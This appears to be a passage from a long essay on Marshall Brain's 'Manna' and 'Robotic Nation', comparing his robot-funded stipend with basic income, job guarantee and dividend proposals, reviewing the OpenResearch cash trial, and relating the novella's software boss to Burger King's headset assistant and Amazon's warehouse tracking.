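The stipend leaves most companies in private hands and redistributes some of their income. In *Manna*, Brain instead imagined citizens who own the machines jointly. An American called Eric Renson sells a billion people one $1,000 share each in a corporation. He spends $250 billion of the trillion dollars on land in the Australian outback. He also buys mines and factories and builds robots. The shareholders become self-sufficient for about $600 billion in all, or $600 a person. Australia's existing citizens later decide to join.

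Robots make everything from recycled materials, and each citizen gets 1,000 credits a week. The credits ration limited energy and resources. A home costs 100 to 500 credits a week, and one character who wears a new outfit every day spends about 70 on clothes. Nobody has to earn the credits, because each shareholder already owns an equal part of what the robots use. But membership is not universal, and the narrator escapes from an American welfare dormitory only because his father bought him shares.

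Karl Widerquist's *Review of Marshall Brain, "Manna"* (2014) observes that the story "moves quickly beyond basic income" to a society that no longer needs paid labour. Widerquist, who supports basic income, thought the warning in the American half was the most useful part for fellow supporters. A basic income can start while most people still have jobs, but the Australia Project needs robots that can already do nearly everything. The national mutual fund in *Robotic Freedom* is a small step towards the Australia Project, since citizens would own a fifth of every company.

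Widerquist also noticed how much power the Australians give to a central computer system. The corporation's rules forbid anonymity, and the system records every walk to the park. He wrote that the book ignores the fear of misuse, but *Manna* does address it briefly. A character explains that the system cannot be taken over because it acts consciously, with a stricter moral code than most people have. Citizens who doubted this claim about the system's morals would have little means of resisting, because they would depend on the system for their homes and food as completely as American workers had depended on employers.

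### Other ways to share the gains

Rifkin wanted to share out the remaining work, and in *Work, Social Capital, and the Rebirth of the Civil Society* he called for a debate in every country on a 30-hour week by 2005. In *Mother Jones* he had suggested tax credits for companies that shortened their week and shared their profits. Hewlett-Packard in France and BMW in Germany had cut hours without cutting weekly pay, and workers had agreed to shifts that could keep expensive machinery running around the clock. That makes sense for a factory that can sell the extra output, but a restaurant gains little from staying open overnight, when it has few customers. Brain would have welcomed a shorter week but did not expect employers to agree to it.

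Rifkin (1995) proposed paid community service for people without jobs. *Choosing Our Future* pictures an America in 2045 where fewer than 20 percent of adults work full time. Most people receive vouchers from local government for looking after children, tending parks or helping in art galleries. A value-added tax on high-tech goods and services pays for the vouchers. Because recipients have to work, this is not a basic income, and someone has to decide which activities count.

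Ford wanted to tax the gains from automation and give most of the population a supplementary income. By 2015 he was calling for a guaranteed basic income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee preferred a negative income tax, a payment to people with low earnings that shrinks as their earnings rise. They would create it by expanding the earned income tax credit, an existing subsidy for low-paid American workers. Their reason, taken from Voltaire, was that work saves people from boredom, vice and need.

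Widerquist's *Review of "The Second Machine Age"* (2014) argues that this is no reason to choose one scheme over the other. If a negative income tax guarantees $12,000 and takes back 30 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earns $20,000 loses $6,000 of the payment and ends up with $26,000. Under a basic income of $12,000 with a 30 percent income tax, the same person keeps the full payment, pays $6,000 in tax and ends up with the same $26,000. The incentive to work is therefore identical. The basic income looks more expensive in a government budget only because the government pays out more and collects the difference back in tax.

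### Yang's plan in the same dollars

Yang's Freedom Dividend, a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, was much smaller than Brain's stipend. Consumer prices rose by about 39 percent between 2003 and 2019, so $25,000 in Brain's dollars was worth about $34,700 when Yang was campaigning:

| In 2019 dollars | Brain's stipend | Freedom Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $34,700 | $12,000 |
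| Recipients | About 300 million, including children | 236 million adults |
| Gross cost | $10.4 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Share of 2019 GDP | 48 percent | 13 percent |

According to Yang's campaign page, *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, he would have paid for the dividend with a 10 percent value-added tax, savings on existing benefits, taxes on top earners and pollution, and $800 billion to $900 billion a year in revenue from faster growth. People on some welfare programmes would have had to choose between those benefits and the dividend.

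In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, Pomerleau estimated that the plan would fall short by about $1.5 trillion a year. Much of his disagreement with Yang is about growth. Pomerleau expected the higher taxes to discourage work and shrink the economy by 3 percent, which would cost the government $124 billion a year instead of bringing in more than $800 billion. He calculated that Yang would have to cut the payment to $750 a month and raise the value-added tax to 22 percent to balance the budget.

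That would change who gains. According to Yang's page, a person would have to spend $120,000 a year before a 10 percent tax used up the dividend, even if shops passed on the whole tax and no goods were exempt. With $9,000 a year and a 22 percent tax, the same calculation gives about $41,000. People who spend modestly would still gain, but many middle-class households would not.

Other economists had different objections. Jacobson (2019), in *Andrew Yang's universal basic income proposal, explained*, quotes Bryan Caplan, who expected people to work much less and thought it senseless to pay those who did not need the money. Steve Fazzari put the net cost at only about 3.3 percent of GDP but thought a job guarantee might be better. Roger Noll favoured changes to the earned income tax credit, as did Acemoglu in *Why universal basic income is a bad idea* (Daily Maverick, 2019). The credit costs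 far less and rewards work, which suits an economy where people have jobs that pay too little. But it would not help the people Brain had in mind, who would have no earnings to top up.

### Would people stop working?

Brain answered the fear of idleness with examples from his own life. His wife had left a well-paid engineering job to raise their children, his parents-in-law were enjoying retirement on Social Security and a pension, and he had rich friends who volunteered and started businesses. None of them had become an alcoholic, which answers the readers who had predicted widespread drunkenness. But economists worry about people leaving paid work, as his wife and her parents had done. Brain would have been happy with that outcome once robots were doing the work. Until then, the taxes that pay for the stipend depend partly on people continuing to earn.

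The research group OpenResearch ran a much better test, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The group randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed that AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

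Vivalt and colleagues found that the payments lowered labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Compared with the control group, recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year, or about 15 cents for each dollar they received, which still left them more than $10,000 a year better off. Most kept working, but the result contradicts the claim on Yang's page that only new mothers and students work less when they receive cash.

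Brain also hoped that people would use the money to retrain and create. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant effect on degrees, although younger people may have pursued more education. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year only. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a drop in employment of about 4 percentage points for people under 30 and no significant change for those over 30.

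The trial paid about a third of Brain's stipend in real terms, recipients knew it would end, and nobody had to pay higher taxes for it. A permanent stipend of $25,000 in 2003 dollars could reduce work by much more, especially in low-paid jobs. Smaller schemes have multiplied since. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 American pilots in ten years, and Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes some in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Pilots can show how recipients spend the money, but not how wages, rents and taxes would change if everyone received it.

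### Proposals in 2026

Several proposals now resemble parts of Brain's plan. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that Altman wants people to own a share of the productivity AI generates, while Elon Musk has called for a government-funded "Universal High Income". Musk's idea is closer to the stipend and Altman's to the national mutual fund. The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2024) comes closer still in *A Tax on Robots*, which proposes making large technology companies issue new shares to a public trust that would pay everyone a dividend. He argues that taxpayers and users helped to build these companies' capital and deserve a return on it, whereas Brain justified his fund by claiming that companies overcharge their customers.

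A dividend from shares rises and falls with profits. If AI makes its owners rich while wages fall, the dividend grows when people need it most. But if competition drives down the price of AI, customers gain through cheaper goods and the dividend may stay small. A fixed stipend protects people better from that uncertainty, but the government has to fund it in bad years as well as good ones.

Other proposals keep the link between income and work. Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). That is about $52,000 a year for a full-time worker. Brain rejected government employment in 2003 because he did not want tens of millions of people in "meaningless jobs", though Rifkin's list of community work suggests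 they could do useful work.

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) proposes insurance to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. The proposal fits the danger Ford described in 2009, that people could lose their wages faster than the economy can adjust. But transition insurance is designed for a temporary disruption, so it would be a poor substitute for Brain's stipend if the jobs never came back.

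## How Manna and Robotic Nation have been cited

Some readers of *Manna* remember its opening much better than the Australia Project. In the first two chapters, a computer program takes over the work of managers, years before robots can do the work of the managers' subordinates. In his essays, Brain treats machine vision as the condition for a robotic takeover. The program in the novella doesn't need machine vision because it uses employees as its eyes and hands.

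### Software as the boss

The story begins in Cary, North Carolina, in the first restaurant of a fictional chain called Burger-G. The restaurant has a PC in the back corner running a program called Manna, but no walking robots. The program uses data from the cash registers to estimate when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning. Customers can press help buttons around the restaurant if they see a problem.

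Manna turns this information into a list of tasks and assigns them one at a time through a synthesised voice in each employee's headset. The voice tells an employee cleaning the restroom to put out a warning cone. The employee says "OK", the voice says to prop the door open, and they continue like this until the job is done. The program may then send someone else to inspect the work. The fifteen-year-old narrator finds the headset creepy for a day and then rather restful. His father tells him that he is "nothing but a piece of a robot".

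After three months of tests, the workers' performance has nearly doubled, and Burger-G installs Manna nationwide. It cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 per person. These are only 6 percent of the jobs at its 1,000 restaurants, which employ about 50 people each. Tighter staffing and faster work save another $150 million, so most of the gain comes from the people who stay. Other chains then have to install similar software to compete, just as rival airlines have to remove their pilots in *Robots-in-2015*.

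In the second chapter, Brain gives each new version of the program more power over the staff:

- Version 2.0 phones and emails employees, and calls in replacements for anyone who fails to turn up.
- Version 3.0 can fire people. A friend of the narrator who is late for the third time works normally for half an hour, until the voice directs him to the back of the store, where a security guard is waiting with the papers.
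- Version 4.0 hires outside contractors and times every task. An employee who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds hears that the industry average is 3 minutes 30, and anyone who is slow too often loses the job.

The program counts down breaks minute by minute and staggers them. A friend who works in a giant supermarket walks six or eight miles a day without meeting a colleague.

The Manna software gets its power over workers mainly from the records that employers exchange. Any company with the software can look up how punctual and quick an applicant was in earlier jobs, and a bad record makes a person almost unemployable. The program eventually manages about half of American workers. Those who quit can only move to another employer that uses the same software and pays the minimum wage. Unlike the workers in *Robotic Nation*, many workers in *Manna* keep their jobs at first but lose their bargaining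 power. This part of *Manna* is closer to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's account of falling pay than anything in Brain's essays is.

The wage argument has a gap, because shared records would identify the best workers as well as the worst. A restaurant that could see how fast an applicant cleaned would have a reason to offer a fast one more money. Brain's argument therefore depends on mass unemployment to hold wages down. In his account, dismissed managers, office staff whose jobs have gone overseas and people replaced by automated checkouts all compete for the same work.

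Computer vision matures about ten years later, when the narrator is about to start work as a teacher. Manna eventually takes over his job too, and he ends up in a welfare dormitory, where the government feeds the residents and puts contraceptives in the water. Brain originally dated the first Manna system to 2010 but removed the years from the story in March 2012.

### Headsets and scanners in real workplaces

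Researchers now call this algorithmic management, the use of software instead of human supervisors to direct, monitor and assess workers. Burger King's version looks a lot like the restaurant in the story. In February 2026 the chain was testing a voice assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Through their headsets, employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item or tell it to take a sold-out item off the digital menus. Patty also alerts the manager when the drinks machine runs low on Diet Coke, or when a customer reports a dirty bathroom by scanning a code, which works almost exactly like Brain's help button.

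Patty can also detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Burger King denied tracking individuals, and said the system was for coaching, "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Ellichipuram (2026), in *Burger King pilots AI chatbot in employee headsets*, more bluntly says its purpose is to monitor how employees speak to customers. Both descriptions could be accurate if managers see a friendliness figure for the whole restaurant. But the denial is about how Burger King uses the data, and the company could change that.

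Online commenters quickly linked Patty to *Manna*, and one posted the address of the first chapter under a report on the test. Both systems talk to fast-food workers through a headset, but Manna dictates every movement and replaces the manager, whereas Patty mostly answers questions and flags problems for a manager to deal with. Neither Durbin nor Ellichipuram describes Patty timing tasks or firing anyone. Burger King planned to offer the platform that includes Patty to all its American restaurants later in 2026.

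Amazon's warehouses are closer to the story in how they put workers under time pressure. Cheon and Erickson (2025) report on two years of research with the workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*. Cheon followed three online communities run by workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. She had no access to the warehouses, and none of the interviewees was a manager. The study therefore describes how workers who use online forums see the system, but it can't establish how typical their experiences are.

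Every item, shelf and worker in the warehouse has a barcode. The tracking software uses the time between scans to calculate how many items each worker handles in an hour. Workers in the online communities said that a newly hired picker, who fetches goods from the shelves, was expected to handle more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in the busiest season. One interviewee said that even 99.6 percent of the target counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. If a worker scans nothing for three to five minutes, the software may record "time off task", which the worker then has to explain. Another interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. As in Brain's supermarket, people at neighbouring workstations had little chance to talk.

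Unlike in *Manna*, human managers at Amazon remain powerful. Cheon and Erickson found that managers decide whether a gap in the record was the worker's fault, and that they can alter the data. The scanners don't record some work, such as restocking stations or teaching a colleague, so somebody has to enter it by hand. The system wrongly recorded one worker as being on break for an hour, and the worker was able to get this corrected because of a good relationship with management. Interviewees also described managers who edited the records to improve their own figures. Brain's narrator mentions that Manna, unlike a human boss, never yells at anyone, whereas Amazon's workers have to meet the software's requirements and also stay on good terms with the person who can correct its records.

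The Amazon workers have also found ways to cheat. One picker printed the barcodes for the shelves and items and scanned them without walking anywhere. Others log out for five minutes so that the software assigns an awkward route to someone else. Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed among factory workers, who enjoyed beating their quotas and so produced more for their employer. *Manna*'s first two chapters contain nothing like this. The Amazon study suggests that workers learn what the software measures and adjust accordingly, whereas Brain assumed that software which measures everything would also control everything.

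Managers were less visible in the British warehouses and delivery companies that Craig Gent studied for his book *Cyberboss* (2024). Protean's *The Workplace Arms Race*, a review of the book, quotes his view that these workers are not so much "being replaced by computers" as "being managed by them". That supports the first part of Brain's sequence, in which software takes over supervision while people still do the physical work, but not the later part, in which the same people lose their jobs. Neither the Amazon study nor the review describes employers exchanging performance records, which Manna relies on to blacklist workers nationwide. In a passage quoted by boundary 2 online, Gent also writes of "high-turnover jobs", which suggests that many workers still see some point in leaving.

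### Who cited Brain, and for what

The earliest citations were about basic income. In his September 2003 column, Hughes traced Brain's proposal past the 1964 committee to the French thinkers Condorcet, Saint-Simon and Fourier. He contrasted it with Hanson's suggestion that people should buy shares and live off the dividends. Hughes quoted the first line of *Manna* but did not discuss the idea of software as a manager. He also wrote that Brain would pay every American adult, although Brain's proposal included children.

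*Robots*, a May 2004 post on the blog Amor Mundi, repeated Hughes's sentence about adults word for word. It cited Brain mainly to argue that the wealth robots create goes to their owners. The blogger described Hughes as a friend and collaborator, and Hughes was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to enhance human beings. These two citations therefore show that Brain had readers in one small circle, but they are little evidence of his reputation outside it.

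A U.S. News article on industrial robots brought Brain to a wider audience in March 2004, calling "Robotic Nation" an "influential online manifesto". *Robots in the factory* (2004), a post on Brain's own Robotic Nation blog, reproduces the passage, which does not name anyone the essay had influenced. The article also quoted a critic called Miller, who argued that if robots displaced enough workers, wages would fall until the robots were no longer cheaper. In Miller's view, automation might lower pay but should not leave people unemployable.

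Brain replied that nobody could compete on wages with a machine that runs day and night and needs no health insurance. He cited a manufacturer that had bought four used robots for $40,000. He wrote that they had "replaced human workers", but according to the article the firm got more output from the same number of workers and avoided hiring new ones. The example shows how automation can hold back job growth, a weaker claim than the one he was defending. Miller's forecast of lower pay also resembles the middle stage of *Manna*, where people keep working for the minimum wage.

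In 2007 a user of the question site Ask MetaFilter asked for help identifying a story whose author and title they had forgotten. *Know a short story where service-worker drones started being managed* (so_necessary, 2007) described instructions given through a headset, the disappearance of middle managers and the sharing of records between employers. The user was unsure how the story ended and thought it might have involved uploading people to a virtual world. Another user identified *Manna* within 15 minutes. Several people in the discussion praised the opening, and one complained that the rest drifted into "some kind of communist manifesto". A single conversation cannot establish what most readers remember, but the people who linked Patty to the story in 2026 also picked out the headset.

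Fernhout (2009), in *Marshall Brain's Robotic Nation & comments*, recommended the essays to a mailing list about open manufacturing. He had at first found them timid, because he expected machines far more intelligent than people and thought jobs a minor issue by comparison. On rereading, he admired Brain for explaining the problem in terms that an ordinary person could act on. He also quoted a character in *Manna* who points out that the narrator's family lived on $300 a day and did nothing to help the billions of people who lived on a dollar or two.

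Fernhout mainly criticized Brain for missing a better reply to economists who expect new spending to create new jobs. Fernhout argued that healthy people eventually have enough, and that much of the United States and Europe had already reached that point. If true, this would address a gap in Brain's case, because the economy could run short of work even without robots that can do everything. But Fernhout was thinking mostly of possessions such as toaster ovens and snowmobiles, and people who have enough of those may still want more nursing, teaching or entertainment.

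Ford's footnote about the "Robotic Nation" blog appeared in the same year. In August 2010, Fabius Maximus published *The coming Robotic Nation*, a blog post on Brain, three weeks after a post on Ford. The post on Brain consists almost entirely of excerpts from his essays and does not compare his argument with Ford's.

Later references are scattered. Widerquist's 2014 review is a rare discussion of *Manna* by a scholar, and no research paper citing *Manna* or *Robotic Nation* has been found. The notes for a Vanishing Gradients podcast episode with the data scientist Jeremy Howard list *Manna* next to *Ghost Work* and *Uberland*, two non-fiction books about people who work through digital platforms. Users of the technology forum Hacker News posted links to *Manna* at least seven times between 2011 and 2024, and those seven posts drew eight comments.

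When Brain died in November 2024, the tribute on his old website, Crooks's *Remembering Marshall Brain, Founder of HowStuffWorks*, focused more on his teaching than on his forecasts. It introduces him through his explanations of things like rocket engines, smoke detectors and laughter. One news report did mention "Robotic Nation" and its forecast of job losses, and described Brain as well known among futurists and transhumanists. The only known references from 2025 and 2026 are the online comments about Patty.

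### Influence and resemblance

Ford is the only one of the later writers known to have cited Brain. His footnote shows that he knew the blog, but not that he took his argument from it. His best-known example, the radiologist, contradicts Brain's view of which jobs would go first. Both men describe similar shelf-stocking robots, and Ford could have borrowed the idea, but he could equally have thought of it himself, since stocking shelves is an obvious job to automate.

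Brynjolfsson and McAfee are not known to have cited Brain, and neither is Yang. Yang's list of threatened occupations overlaps heavily with Brain's, but both men were looking for the work that employs the most Americans, so their lists would have been similar anyway. Brain and Rifkin both worried that workers without wages would stop being customers. Brain may have read Rifkin, but there is no record that he did or that he cited him. Brain began "Robotic Nation" with a family trip to McDonald's, where an employee showed his children how to order from a kiosk.

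The same caution applies to Patty and to Amazon's scanners. Burger King consulted franchise owners about its system, as Ellichipuram reports, and no evidence connects the design to *Manna*. Protean traces algorithmic management back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, who argued in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that managers could gain more control over workers by breaking jobs into precise steps. Brain's narrator similarly compares life under Manna to an assembly line. Companies that wanted to time and direct their workers did not need the idea from *Manna*, because they already had a century of practice to draw on.
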